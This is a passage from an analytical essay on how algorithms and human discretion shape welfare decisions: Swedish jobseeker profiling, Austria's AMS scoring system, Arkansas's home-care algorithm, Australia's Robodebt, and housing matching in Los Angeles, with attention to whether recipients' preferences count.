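A caseworker whose clients do badly may have had harder cases. Rambjer could largely rule this out because jobseekers chose a meeting time without knowing whom they would meet, and the booking system assigned them to caseworkers more or less at random. She confirmed that characteristics such as age, gender and education barely predicted which kind of caseworker a person got. The caseworkers also did not coach jobseekers or monitor their job search, so they affected people's employment mainly through the decision.

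A harder problem is that nobody can observe how a person in a programme would have done alone. Rambjer dealt with it using a method that other economists had applied to American judges' pre-trial decisions:

1. Take everyone whose score is above some cut-off.
2. For each caseworker, work out what share of these people she left to search alone, and how many of that share found work.
3. Draw a line through the results for all caseworkers and extend it to an imaginary caseworker who left everyone to search alone.

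The end of the line is an estimate of how the whole group would have done if caseworkers had followed the algorithm at that cut-off and given no one in it a programme.

She measures needs-based allocation by the employment rate among people left to search for work alone. When two decision-makers leave the same share of people alone, the one with the higher rate has done better at reserving programmes for people who need them. The caseworkers' rate was 1.3 percentage points below the algorithm's, and only 20% of them beat it. The algorithm's rate was 1.8 points above that of random choice, so the caseworkers' was about 0.5 points above random. One sentence in the paper describes the caseworkers as worse than random, which contradicts its table and the arithmetic.

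The agency's managers also weakened the algorithm by adjusting its cut-offs to favour people who had already been unemployed for a long time. The raw score would have outperformed random choice by 2.8 points. The adjustment reduced that advantage by about one point, nearly as much as the caseworkers' overrides did.

To measure efficiency, Rambjer compared caseworkers who overrode often with those who rarely did. She estimates that moving from no overrides to the average rate lowered the share of people in full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points. Earnings were about 3% lower over six and twelve months. The effect on employment at twelve months was smaller, and she could not distinguish it from zero.

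Twelve months may be too short to judge a long training course, which keeps people out of work while they attend. Rambjer counts only full-time work, so someone who wanted a part-time job and got one appears as a failure. The study also leaves out people under 25 and people who went to local offices. Those who went to the offices often did so because they needed a translator or had no electronic ID, and they may be the jobseekers who most need a person to talk to.

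The caseworkers had also seen the recommendation before deciding, so the study cannot show how well they would have done without it. An experiment in American child protection gave only some workers access to an algorithm. Stockholm University's *New Working Paper* reports that access reduced hospital admissions linked to maltreatment, especially in disadvantaged groups. A tool can improve people's decisions even if it would do better alone.

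The human baseline in Sweden was therefore low, at least on these two measures. The algorithm that outperformed the caseworkers was also mediocre, classifying 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random guessing. The agency replaced it in April 2023 with a version that reached 74.9%.

### What the caseworkers knew

Caseworkers had to give a reason when they overrode a recommendation of job search assistance. Rambjer read and classified the reasons. For each group, she then compared the share that found full-time work within six months with the 55.6% she would expect from random assignment.

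| Reason for letting the person search alone | Cases | Difference from 55.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Had a job or would soon start one | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 points |
| Sat on a company's board | 448 | −17.5 points |
| Already had help from a body funded by employers and unions | 295 | −16.5 points |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 points |

Much of what the caseworkers knew was routine information that a better form could have collected, such as whether the person had a job starting next month, which matters a great deal. The 502 cases in which the caseworker expected the person to find work come closest to skilled judgement. These people did find work more often than the benchmark, but the comparison is rough because people the algorithm recommended for job search assistance differ from jobseekers in general.

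Only the last reason, which accounts for 195 of the 2,604 cases in the table (about 7%), is plainly the jobseeker's own preference. Some people declined the programme, and the caseworker let them search alone. Only about 24% of them had full-time work six months later. Nobody knows whether the programme would have helped them, and some may have declined for reasons that also made it hard to work, so the figure doesn't show that they were wrong to decline.

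These cases also do not show how much influence jobseekers had. To work that out, Rambjer would need to know how many people declined but had to go anyway. Caseworkers did not have to explain the other 15,000 or so overrides, so many of those could also have reflected jobseekers' preferences, or almost none.

The service's rules give jobseekers' preferences a limited role. Caseworkers should consider them and must let a jobseeker explain why she disagrees. If her reasons don't change the caseworker's assessment of her prospects or eligibility, the caseworker can assign her to the programme against her will. If she still refuses, a monitoring unit decides whether to impose a sanction. Under these rules, a jobseeker has a strong argument if she starts a job in six weeks, but a weak one if she simply doesn't want to go. English housing law makes a similar distinction between wishes and needs.

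The standard questions cover what job a person would prefer, what she would like to study and whether anything stops her from moving or commuting, but not what kind of help she wants.

*Tenure and street-level bureaucrats*, a study of an earlier Swedish profiling tool, notes that discretion could support democracy by letting the people most affected by decisions voice their opinions. Caseworkers who act on those opinions may do worse on Rambjer's measures, since she suggests that taking preferences into account could lower both needs-based allocation and efficiency. A caseworker who excused a reluctant Karin from a useful course would represent her better but worsen the figures. The study gives good evidence that overrides did not help people find work sooner, but it does not show whether they gave jobseekers more say.

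### How discretion can hurt clients

Anyone whose results depend on placing people in jobs has a reason to favour those who are easiest to place. To counter this, Sweden pays its private providers more for jobseekers with poorer predicted chances of finding work. The employment service introduced these payments at the same time as the algorithm and a rule tying programmes to predicted risk. The share of long-term unemployed people in programmes then rose significantly, but the effect of the payments can't be separated from that of the other two changes.

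The caseworkers in Rambjer's study could not earn such payments, yet they also moved programme places towards people with better chances than those the algorithm would have chosen. They may have thought these people would benefit more, but if so, the employment figures suggest they were mostly wrong.

Discretion also makes a jobseeker's result depend on which caseworker she happens to get. Caseworkers placed between 3% and 29% of their clients in programmes and left the rest to search alone. Some of that spread is chance variation, since a few caseworkers had only about 50 cases. But *What makes a good caseworker?* also found sizable differences between caseworkers in how quickly their clients found jobs, at Swedish offices that assign jobseekers to caseworkers by date of birth. Caseworkers with two years' experience did better than newer ones. Having been unemployed themselves did not, on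 its own, make caseworkers better at helping clients find work.

The algorithm recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden. Rambjer thought this gap was wider than the groups' different job prospects justified. Caseworkers narrowed it, mainly by sending more Swedish-born people to programmes, so the final shares were 15.3% and 12.7%. Their overrides were associated with lower employment among the Swedish-born and had no clear effect on immigrants. Caseworkers also sent more men than women to programmes, although the algorithm had recommended programmes for slightly more women.

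Rambjer treats a programme place as an advantage and so describes the algorithm as biased in favour of immigrants. But a place is a burden for someone who doesn't want the course and could lose benefits by refusing it. It is hard to say which group the algorithm favoured without knowing who wanted the places.

Caseworkers also have little time to find out what people want. A Swedish jobseeker has no personal caseworker and may meet a different one each time, so the next caseworker may not know about a wish that nobody wrote down. At one Vienna employment office in 2015, each adviser had about 250 clients, until extra staff temporarily cut the number to about 100 for clients born between January and March. Lipsky observed that overloaded staff process people in bulk, which fits an office like that, and the same worry recurred in Austria's dispute over its own algorithm.

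### Austria's three groups

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a scoring system in 2016 and planned to make it compulsory for advisers from January 2021. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of the country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, lists the system's inputs: age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairments, caring responsibilities, occupational group, previous career, the regional job market and the length of the current case. The system used them to sort jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low job prospects. People in the high group had more than a 66% chance of working for at least three months in the next seven.

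The AMS intended to give most support to the middle group, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. This plan might well have favoured Emil, whereas Sweden's algorithm would put Karin first. Favouring the middle group resembles allocation by benefit, but the Austrian score also measured only a person's prospects, so the AMS could not tell from it whether people in that group would gain most from a programme. If they would not, the plan would have moved help away from those in most need without putting more people in work.

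Austrian law says the employment service should, as far as possible, find people jobs that match their wishes. But the scoring system's inputs did not include what a jobseeker wanted, except perhaps her occupational group, so her preferences could have influence only through the adviser. The system also ignored her motivation, debts, addiction and housing.

The AMS gave advisers the right to disagree with the score, which AMS (2020) described in training slides as a "second opinion". In a script for client conversations, the AMS told advisers to explain that nobody could alter the calculation, but that the adviser's own assessment always counted for more. Advisers also had to discuss a client's wishes and expectations with her. If she disagreed about her prospects, they had to record her view of them in the agreement setting out her support, but the rule gave that view no particular weight.

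NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025) lists further safeguards, including an ombuds office, training against bias and monitoring to catch advisers who routinely accepted the score. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2019) also promised an outside evaluation of the system in practice. But the system never launched nationwide, so there is no Austrian override rate to compare with Sweden's 13.5%.

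The data protection authority blocked the system in August 2020. It argued that the AMS lacked a proper legal basis for the scoring, and that advisers with less time for each client might simply adopt the computer's result. The Federal Administrative Court ruled in favour of the AMS that December, because advisers made the final decision.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling in December 2023. It relied on a judgment about credit scores that the EU's Court of Justice had issued earlier that month, which held that a score can count as an automated decision if it largely determines what a human does next. Advisers' formal right to the last word was therefore not enough to rule out an automated decision. The lower court had to establish what else advisers would consider and how much weight they would give it. This is close to a preference-change test applied to the score, since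 the court must determine how far the decision follows one input.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. It found that advisers kept full authority and could use additional information to override the system, as Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports. The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. The AMS had already deleted all the system's data in 2020, losing most of an investment of about €2.5 million. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not bring the project back and that today one would probably use AI instead.

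Swedish caseworkers' frequent overrides suggest that advisers won't necessarily approve whatever an algorithm recommends, but Austria had no chance to find out how its own advisers would behave. Austrian clients seem to like their advisers: the AMS reports high and rising satisfaction and says people describe them as friendly, competent and focused on solutions. In the same statement, Kopf said that jobseekers want better jobs and that the service still has to match people and employers more accurately.

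## Automated welfare decisions in Arkansas and Australia

Swedish caseworkers could overrule their software, and Austria promised its advisers the same right. In 2016, Arkansas took that power away from the nurses who assessed disabled people for home care, although the nurses still visited people's homes. The same year, Australia fully launched an online system for recovering welfare overpayments and tried to minimize officials' involvement. Recipients in both places complained, and courts later agreed with many of them. But they complained about lost care and unexplained debts, which doesn't show whether they noticed that nobody could act on what they said.

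### The nurse's visit

Arkansas pays carers to help elderly and disabled people at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing, so they can stay out of nursing homes. The money comes from Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. One recipient, Bradley Ledgerwood, has cerebral palsy and has served as an alderman in the town of Cash. His parents look after him. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) records that the state used to pay for 56 hours of their care a week, based on a nurse's assessment.

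Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide for recipients named after the programme, explains how these assessments changed. Until 2013, a nurse visited, asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of care the person would get. From 2013, the nurse asked more than 280 questions but still decided the hours. From 2016, the nurse asked the same questions, but software decided the hours.

In 2016 the interview stayed much the same, but the nurse lost most of her power over the result. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been getting 56 hours of care a week, the maximum. An assessor came that year, asked familiar questions about eating and using the toilet, typed in the answers and told her she would now get 32. Dobbs's condition had not improved, and she protested. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, the assessor replied, "Sorry, that's what the computer is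 showing me." A kinder assessor who recorded the same answers would have had to give Dobbs the same hours.

### From answers to hours

The software used a method called Resource Utilization Groups. Only about 60 of the answers counted. A flowchart used them to sort each person into one of 23 groups, and everyone in a group got the same hours:

weekly hours = h(g(a))

Here a is the set of answers that counted, g is the flowchart that uses them to assign a group, and h is the table of hours for each group.

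Some answers recorded diagnoses, treatments and symptoms, such as diabetes, dialysis or weight loss. Others scored how much help a person needed with a task, from 0 for independent to 6 for totally dependent. The score for eating covered getting food into the mouth but not preparing the meal. A recipient's account of her daily life could raise her hours only if it led the nurse to change one of these answers and the new answer moved her into a group with more hours. Dobbs could explain that she had to stay in the same position for 11 hours after her aide put her to bed, but this could not raise her hours if the nurse had already given her the right score for moving in bed.

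The nurse still had some discretion in deciding whether someone needed "limited assistance", which scored 3, or "extensive assistance", which scored 4. For some people, one point on one of a few items made a difference of dozens of hours a month. But nurses did not know how the algorithm worked, so a nurse who wanted to help could easily raise a score that made no difference and leave the important one unchanged. Her managers could not have advised her, as the head of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the agency who could explain it.

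State officials defended the change by arguing that nurses' freedom had allowed favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though recipients replied that the state had produced no evidence of this. The concern was reasonable, since Swedish caseworkers differed widely in how they used their discretion. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* says the federal government approved the programme on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who began developing such tools in the 1980s, argued that they help states share out limited care using evidence from research. He also said he had advised Arkansas to phase in the changes and let staff adjust the results, and that the state had not listened.

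Fries's method ranked the groups by their relative need for care, and the state set the hours for each group. The state later admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it used to set them. If Arkansas had kept the same groups and doubled the hours, far fewer people would have complained, but what recipients said about their own needs would have counted for just as little.

### How large the cuts were

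A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. The state didn't release figures on how many hours they had lost, so the estimates come from recipients and their lawyers. About 100 people went to Legal Aid over the following year or so. Most of them had been getting at least 40 hours a week and had lost between 20% and 60%. The people who later sued in state court put their average loss at 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

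These figures probably overstate the typical cut, because people who lost the most care had the most reason to call a lawyer. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the litigation, estimated in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care* that most recipients went from about eight hours of care a day to about five. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the state's finding that fewer than half had lost any hours.

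The other 53% kept their hours or gained some. What they told the nurse no longer influenced how many hours they received either, but they had little reason to suspect this.

### Errors in the software

Ledgerwood contacted De Liban after the state cut his hours. In 2016, Legal Aid sued in federal court on behalf of Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs, an elderly woman with Alzheimer's disease. The lawyers knew only that a computer was somehow involved when they sued, and they learned about the algorithm through the lawsuit.

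During the trial, De Liban asked Fries to use Jacobs's assessment to sort her into a group himself. His result differed from that of the state's software. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that it had used the wrong calculation and promised to restore Jacobs's hours.

The company that ran the software for the state had installed a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes. Fries later estimated that this disadvantaged about 19% of recipients, although he thought the choice between versions was marginal and would not call it an error. The company had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, so hundreds of people received the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Its president accepted that this was the company's mistake.

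None of these people could have found the problem by looking at their own hours. Jacobs's family could see that she had lost care, but the new rule might have cut her hours even if it had been applied correctly. De Liban needed a lawsuit and testimony from the algorithm's designer to distinguish an error from a correct cut.

### The Ledgerwood rulings

The lawsuits were about two kinds of notice, and Arkansas lost on both. An agency that cuts someone's care has to tell that person why, so that she can contest the decision. It also has to tell the public what a new rule will do, so that people can object before the rule takes effect.

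The federal case, which concerned notice to individuals, began after the state reduced Ledgerwood's and Jacobs's approved care, according to Judge Marshall's order. Legal Aid won in November 2016. The state then began sending people lists of which answers had changed since their last assessment, and went back to using the algorithm. Dobbs got her hours back after the ruling but then lost them again, with a better explanation from the state but no more say in the decision.

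Seven recipients, including Ledgerwood, then sued in state court over the state's public notice of the change. In February 2017 a county judge, Wendell Griffen, temporarily barred the state from using the algorithm to cut their hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order that November. It agreed that the recipients faced irreparable harm and were likely to win, and held that they did not have to go through the agency's own appeals before challenging the rule. In May 2018, Griffen ruled that the notice had not described the nature and significance of the change, and he barred the algorithm for everyone in the programme until the state adopted the rule properly. Davis reports in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* that Griffen held the agency in contempt a week later for continuing to use the algorithm.

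Nurses did not regain their discretion over care hours. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* quotes an email from the federal Medicaid agency, which told Arkansas that it "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours." Recipients also went to the legislature, where one man told lawmakers that there was "something seriously jacked up with this", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. A panel backed the state's rules, but one member told recipients that their pressure had led lawmakers to accept that this was not the system they wanted for disabled people.

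The campaign got rid of the algorithm but gave recipients little control over what replaced it. The next system, also algorithmic, found 30% of people in the programme ineligible for any care, according to the advocacy group TechTonic Justice in *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. Many lost their care before they could appeal. Three clients sued, and the state agreed to pay $460,000 and change its procedures, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

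### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

In Australia, people who receive benefits report their pay to Centrelink, the government's benefits service, and get less support in fortnights when they earn more. The tax office holds separate pay figures from employers, which often cover a whole year.

Officials were already comparing welfare recipients' pay with the income they had reported years before Robodebt, the popular name for the scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, and they treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, a mismatch could become a debt without any investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the calculation, which divided a year's pay evenly among its 26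 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose Mia earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second. She claims benefits only while she is out of work and correctly reports that she has no income. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$26,000 that year but gives no dates. The system calculates

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

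| | First half (13 fortnights) | Second half (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged pay per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Pay reported to Centrelink | No claim, so no report | A$0 |

The system records A$1,000 of undeclared income for Mia in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. Under some invented benefit rules, she gets A$500 a fortnight, can earn A$100 without losing anything, and loses 50 cents for each dollar above that. An income of A$1,000 would have reduced her benefit by A$450, so her supposed debt is 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, though she owes nothing. Officials also added a 10% penalty, which brings the total to A$6,435.

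The averaged figure is also wrong for the first half of the year, when it is A$1,000 too low, but this doesn't help Mia because she claimed nothing then. Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned the same amount every fortnight, or if her employer had supplied the exact dates and the system had used them. According to a summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, officials averaged only occasionally before Robodebt, usually with the recipient's agreement and some evidence that her pay was regular. The summary also reports that the department's own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts officials calculated manually.

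### An invitation to reply

The system prompted people to explain the mismatch, but the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), shows that this gave them little protection.

The system averaged Mia's pay if she ignored the letter, or if she logged on and correctly confirmed that she had earned A$26,000 from that employer. Nothing on the screen warned her that confirming the total would lead to averaging. The timing of her earnings counted only if she supplied evidence of it and the department accepted that evidence. Mia could change the result by replying, unlike the students in Lind's experiment who commented on a fixed goal, but she had to prove that she did not owe the money, whereas previously officials had to prove that she did.

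The proof was often hard to find. Officials asked about pay from up to five years earlier, while the department's own website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some people were embarrassed to tell a former boss that they had claimed benefits. The website sometimes crashed or deleted income that people had already declared. Officials had left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people respond online.

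Many people never saw the invitation, because the department wrote to old addresses and to online accounts they no longer checked. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

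### Findings and compensation

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people had been overpaid and did owe money, even when averaging their income gave the wrong amount. Nobody knows how many, or whether their true debts were large enough to be worth collecting.

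The Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her 2023 report. She found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. Officials then removed any mention of averaging from the proposal that went to Cabinet and falsely stated that the way they assessed income would not change. In 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, accepted a misleading explanation from officials and concluded that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers cited his report as proof that the system was lawful.

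Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In 2026 the commission found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the remaining four of corrupt conduct.

In 2020 the Australian government agreed to refund what people had paid on debts calculated by income averaging and to cancel the remaining debts. A class action led to a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission later uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Two claimants used them to seek an appeal, arguing that officials had known the Robodebt scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, which Attorney-General Rowland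 announced in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*. The court approved the settlement in June 2026.

Most eligible people can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The fixed payment is A$1,750 for those who repaid money they did not owe, and A$1,000 for most others if they can show that the debt harmed them. An individual assessment can bring much more, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury, but requires evidence. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* promises laws to exempt the money from tax and from income tests for benefits.

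People had to register to receive compensation. About 125,000 did, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. That is fewer than a third of the 433,000 people against whom the government had raised unlawful debts. Some of the others probably had small claims or did not want to deal with the matter again, but the compensation scheme, like the debt scheme, depended on people answering a government notice.

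### What recipients could tell

People in both places were right that something had gone wrong. An Arkansas recipient could see that her hours had fallen although her health had not improved. An Australian could remember being out of work in months when the government believed she was earning. But neither could work out the rule from this. Dobbs might have thought that the assessor had misjudged her, that the state had cut the budget or that the computer had broken down. A new rule, a table that gave her fewer hours and a coding error would all have looked the same to her.

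Australians at least received a figure for their earnings, but their debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt from it. Some paid money they did not owe because they could not prove their case or could not face trying. Others first heard about the debt from a debt collector, so they had no earlier chance to notice that anyone was ignoring their side.

The complaints are weak evidence that people can sense a loss of influence, because they followed bad results, which can lower people's ratings of even good listening. A better test would have asked Arkansas recipients in 2015 and 2016 how well the nurse had listened, before she told them their hours. If the ratings were the same in both years, recipients' sense of being cared for would not have reflected the nurse's lost ability to act on what she heard. This test wouldn't have worked in Australia, which removed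 the official's attention and judgement together, so anyone who felt ignored could have been reacting to the missing phone number.

Folger's frustration effect may have intensified the Australian complaints, since the department invited people to explain and then raised debts against some who had replied truthfully.

### Notice and appeal as ways to find the rule

An appeal can correct one decision without revealing or changing the rule behind it. At one stage, 196 Arkansas recipients had appealed and only nine had won, mostly Legal Aid clients who won on procedural grounds. Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* points out that even when people win, the algorithm stays the same and the next person has to appeal as well.

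Australian officials took advantage of this. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals repeatedly ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department complied with each ruling and did not appeal, but it kept averaging everyone else's pay. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily cite them. When a recipient named Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case. The government gave way in a second case, Amato, after its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, also concluded that averaging could not prove a debt. In November 2019 the court declared that averaged pay was not enough to prove one. Anyone who judged the rule by the results of individual appeals might have concluded that the system corrected its mistakes.

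A person who gets good notice can make a more informative comparison. In Legal Aid's model appeal letter, she asks the Arkansas agency for all of her assessments and care plans from 2015, 2016 and 2017. If her answers were the same in two of those years but her hours were different, the rule must have changed or someone applied it differently. This is close to a preference-change test in reverse, since it holds the person fixed and looks for a change in the decision procedure. It needs only one person, but she has to know which documents to ask for.

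A lawyer who pools 100 cases can see that people with different nurses and different illnesses lost hours in the same year, which makes a careless nurse an unlikely explanation. A court can order an agency to hand over the algorithm, and an expert can rerun a file through it, as Fries did for Jacobs. The Arkansas Supreme Court made this easier by letting recipients challenge the rule without first losing their individual appeals.

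The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommends that agencies using automated decisions offer a clear path to review, explain the process in plain language on their websites, and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Publishing an algorithm is not enough by itself. The officials responsible for Arkansas's algorithm could not explain it, even though it was only 16 pages long. The online decision trees that Bovens and Zouridis proposed might have helped recipients more.

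### Law, error or lost preferences

One could object that these cases have little to do with preferences. Arkansas failed to give proper notice and ran faulty software, and Australia collected debts without a legal basis. Both would have been scandals even if nobody had wanted a say in the decisions. One way to test this objection is to imagine each system without its errors and see what would still be missing.

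For Robodebt, the objection is largely right. If officials had used Mia's actual pay for each fortnight, they would have found that she owed nothing. Her preferences still wouldn't have affected whether she had a debt, and they shouldn't, because the law bases entitlement on income. In the notation of the preference-change test, the fault was in x, the facts about the person, and not in p, her stated preference. The case shows that officials can ask for someone's account and still decide on false facts, but not that they ignored wishes they had promised to consider.

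The objection is weaker for Arkansas. Dobbs enjoyed going to church and to yard sales, and after the cut she had to weigh trips to church against a clean house. Even if the state had coded every illness correctly, explained every cut and adopted the rule lawfully, she could have told the nurse that those trips mattered more to her than anything else without changing h(g(a)), as long as every scored answer stayed the same. The system was designed so that this preference had no influence on her hours.

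But that doesn't prove she lost influence in 2016. The programme allocated hours by need, and the nurses may have given recipients' wishes little weight even when they had discretion. If the state never promised to weigh preferences, ignoring them could count as faithful representation under its own rules. The nurses' discretion allowed wishes to affect the hours people received, but no study shows how often they did.

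One preference was central to the programme, though, since its stated purpose was to keep people out of institutions. Dobbs wrote that living in one would be a "nightmare". The state also had a financial reason to keep people at home, because it estimated that serving a person there cost about $18,000 a year on average, compared with about $50,000 in an institution. Yet the calculation did not include a check on whether a person could still manage at home with the hours allotted. A nurse who thought the hours were too few could tell Dobbs so but had no power to increase them.

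## Matching homeless people and foster children to homes

An hour of home care is much the same for everyone, but homes differ. A flat that suits one person may be a long bus ride from another's mother, and foster parents who are good with toddlers may struggle with a teenager. Officials who match people to homes therefore need to know what each person wants as well as how badly that person needs help.

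### How Los Angeles fills a flat

In January 2024, Los Angeles had about 75,000 homeless people and 22,266 units of permanent housing for them, most already occupied (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, 2025). The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA) has to give priority to the most vulnerable people, as the federal housing department, HUD, has required of the communities it funds since 2012 (USC Center for AI in Society, *CESTTRR Final Report 2023*).

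For years, staff in shelters and on the street asked people 35 questions about their housing history, risks, daily functioning and wellness. The answers gave a score from 0 to 17, and people who scored 8 or more joined a queue for permanent supportive housing, which combines an affordable flat with services such as case management. But white clients tended to score higher than others, and the score measured vulnerability poorly, so LAHSA stopped ranking people by it and used it only to help decide eligibility. *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training*, a notice from April 2026, describes a 19-item replacement for adults, which also measures vulnerability.

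Until July 2024, each of the city's eight service regions had a few "matchers" who paired people with flats. They considered the score, what the caseworker told them and who was eligible for the building, since some funders reserve flats for veterans or people with HIV. LAHSA has since taken over the matching for supportive housing. It also began to match people whose paperwork was complete, as it announced in *LA CES Shifting to Doc Ready Housing Referrals* (2023). LAist reported that LAHSA planned to have a database match people to shelter beds automatically. These arrangements may not last, because HUD announced on 11 June 2026 that it would immediately suspend all funding to LAHSA and the wider Los Angeles homelessness system.

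A client can tell her caseworker where she wants to live, and the caseworker may tell the matcher, but the assessment topics that Johnston and colleagues list do not include this preference. She gets a formal say only after LAHSA has found her a match, which she can accept or decline.

### What it costs to refuse

Declining a match can be risky. When a client with a temporary rent subsidy is offered a long-term one, LAHSA requires staff to confirm her interest within two days. She is "technically able to decline the match", but LAHSA tells staff to make sure she understands that her current subsidy will run out.

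Some programmes let clients choose their own flat. For certain vouchers, Los Angeles County tells staff to confirm the client's interest and complete the application before the client starts looking for a home. *D.C. Mun. Regs. tit. 29, r. 29-2542* lets people in Washington's supportive housing programme find "a unit of their choice" if it passes an inspection and the rent is reasonable. A woman who wants to live near her sister can look for a home there herself, provided a landlord will rent to her.

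Under San Francisco's codes for failed referrals, which the software company Bitfocus publishes, whether a failed referral counts against a client depends on what she wanted. If she turns down a flat because of its size, kitchen or neighbourhood, even because she wants to live near a sister, staff record "client refused service" and start a refusal procedure, unless she has a supporting request for a reasonable accommodation. If she wants to live with her partner and the programme has no suitable unit, staff attribute the failure to the provider. English housing officers similarly distinguish needs from preferences.

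A client may also accept a flat that she doesn't much want. Let v be the value to her of the flat on offer, w the value of the flat she really wants, and p the chance that refusing will eventually get it for her. If having no home is worth 0, she should accept when

v > p × w

Suppose the flat on offer is worth 40 to her and one near her sister is worth 90. With a 30% chance of getting the second flat if she waits, waiting is worth 27 and she accepts the first, but with a 50% chance, waiting is worth 45 and she refuses it, though her wishes haven't changed. A low refusal rate in a city with few flats may therefore show that people are afraid to wait, rather than that officials have matched them well.

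Figures on results have a similar weakness. LAHSA reports 27,994 permanent housing placements in 2024. The county's development authority, LACDA, has a target of at least 90% of supportive housing tenants being in permanent housing after six months and 85% after a year, but this counts people who stay because they have nowhere else to go. One official told Johnston and colleagues that staff place someone and say "Check! Housed", with little data on whether the match was good. LAHSA could learn more by recording what each client asked for before the offer, what they got and how long they stayed, then comparing clients who got what they asked for with similar clients who did not.

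### What policymakers wanted from AI

Johnston and colleagues interviewed 13 people who influence LAHSA's policies, two of whom had been homeless. To make the discussion concrete, they showed them an AI matching system that other researchers had trained on Los Angeles records. It sends each new client to one of three queues: supportive housing, short-term rental help or services without housing. It is designed to maximise the number of people who leave homelessness, and its developers estimated that it would increase that number by about 300 people, or 2%.

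Ten of the 13 had mixed feelings about AI matching beforehand. Four were more positive by the end, and one remained opposed throughout. Many hoped it would relieve overworked caseworkers, speed up the process and reduce human bias. Human matching had flaws. One interviewee said that if a politician called about a client, staff had to house that person whatever their score. Several also wanted a tool that would show caseworkers which flats a client was eligible for, which could help clients without ranking anyone.

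Interviewees worried most about the data, calling the records "horrible" and "really crappy". Some said that clients or caseworkers exaggerated answers to raise scores. Others feared that AI would reproduce past racism, or that busy staff would treat its suggestions as rules. Interviewees also disagreed about fairness, with some preferring a version that gave racial groups supportive housing at equal rates and others seeing merit in one under which the groups left homelessness at equal rates.

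Four interviewees pointed out that clients have to accept or decline whatever they are offered, and one said their organisation had considered using AI to take preferences into account. The interviewees also said that two homes of the same type might suit a person very differently, because a shared shelter can remind someone of jail and some supportive flats are in older buildings in worse neighbourhoods. The AI system treats all flats in a queue as interchangeable. If a client changed her preferred neighbourhood, she would still be offered the same flat next, and she could influence the location only by refusing it.

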